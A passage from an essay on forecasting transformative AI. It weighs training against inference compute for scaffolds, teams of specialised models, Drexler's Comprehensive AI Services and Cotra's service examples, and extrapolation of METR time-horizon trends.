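This changes if scaffolds make a model trained with much less compute sufficient. Suppose the training run needs only 10²⁸ FLOP, but each copy still needs as much compute to run. The compute used for training could run only about 30,000 copies for a year. If the scaffold also used 80 times as much inference as a plain agent, as LATS could, it could run about 400. A model trained with less compute would probably also need less to run, so these figures are too low, but they show how the limit could move from training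 to inference. A forecast based on training compute alone would miss that limit and could predict a transformation too early.

Forecasters could instead forecast training and inference compute together, which would make the requirement a range of combinations rather than a single number. By Forethought's rule of thumb, a developer who cut training compute tenfold would need 10 to about 125 times more inference compute to compensate, though this exchange works only within a limited range.

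The right combination depends on what is being forecast. An expensive scaffold could bring forward by years the first time an AI system achieves something, because a company might spend a million dollars on inference to solve one valuable problem. The same scaffold could have little effect on when AI changes the world economy, because that requires doing ordinary work billions of times, which makes the cost of each run much more important.

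### Whole systems

The single trained model is a less suitable unit for forecasting the performance of teams of different models. If ten specialised models, each trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, could together do the work of one model trained with 10³² FLOP, the team would need 10³⁰ FLOP of training in total, a hundredth as much. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, developers could train the team about three years before the single model. The team would need even less compute if the specialists were all versions of one pretrained network.

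K. Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, "Comprehensive AI Services", takes this idea furthest. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services with limited jobs, including some that help develop new services. The collection could be very general even if no single model was. A forecaster who accepts this picture would try to predict when the services together will cover enough of the economy.

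Cotra thought that models trained on short problems could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of economically valuable work. In one of her examples, developers train a language model on internet text and then on transcripts of customer service calls. Other software converts the caller's speech to text and the model's replies to speech, and a person can take over when necessary. This service is a system, not just a model, and training it would cost far less than training a transformative model.

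Predicting when many systems like this would add up to transformative AI is much harder. Nobody has a list of the services required, and the total training cost depends on how many of them can share a model. Jobs that no service could do would also hold back the rest, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. Cotra requires human-like learning partly to address this problem, because if a model can learn any job, nobody has to build a new service for each one.

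Another system-level approach is to measure complete agents and extend the trend. METR's time horizons allow this because they capture the combined effect of the model, the scaffold and the inference compute, and they don't require a guess about how much compute a brain uses. But we can't tell from the trend alone what is causing it. If companies could no longer afford larger training runs, a forecast based on compute would immediately predict slower progress, whereas an extrapolated time horizon would keep doubling every 3.6 months until new measurements showed that the trend had changed.
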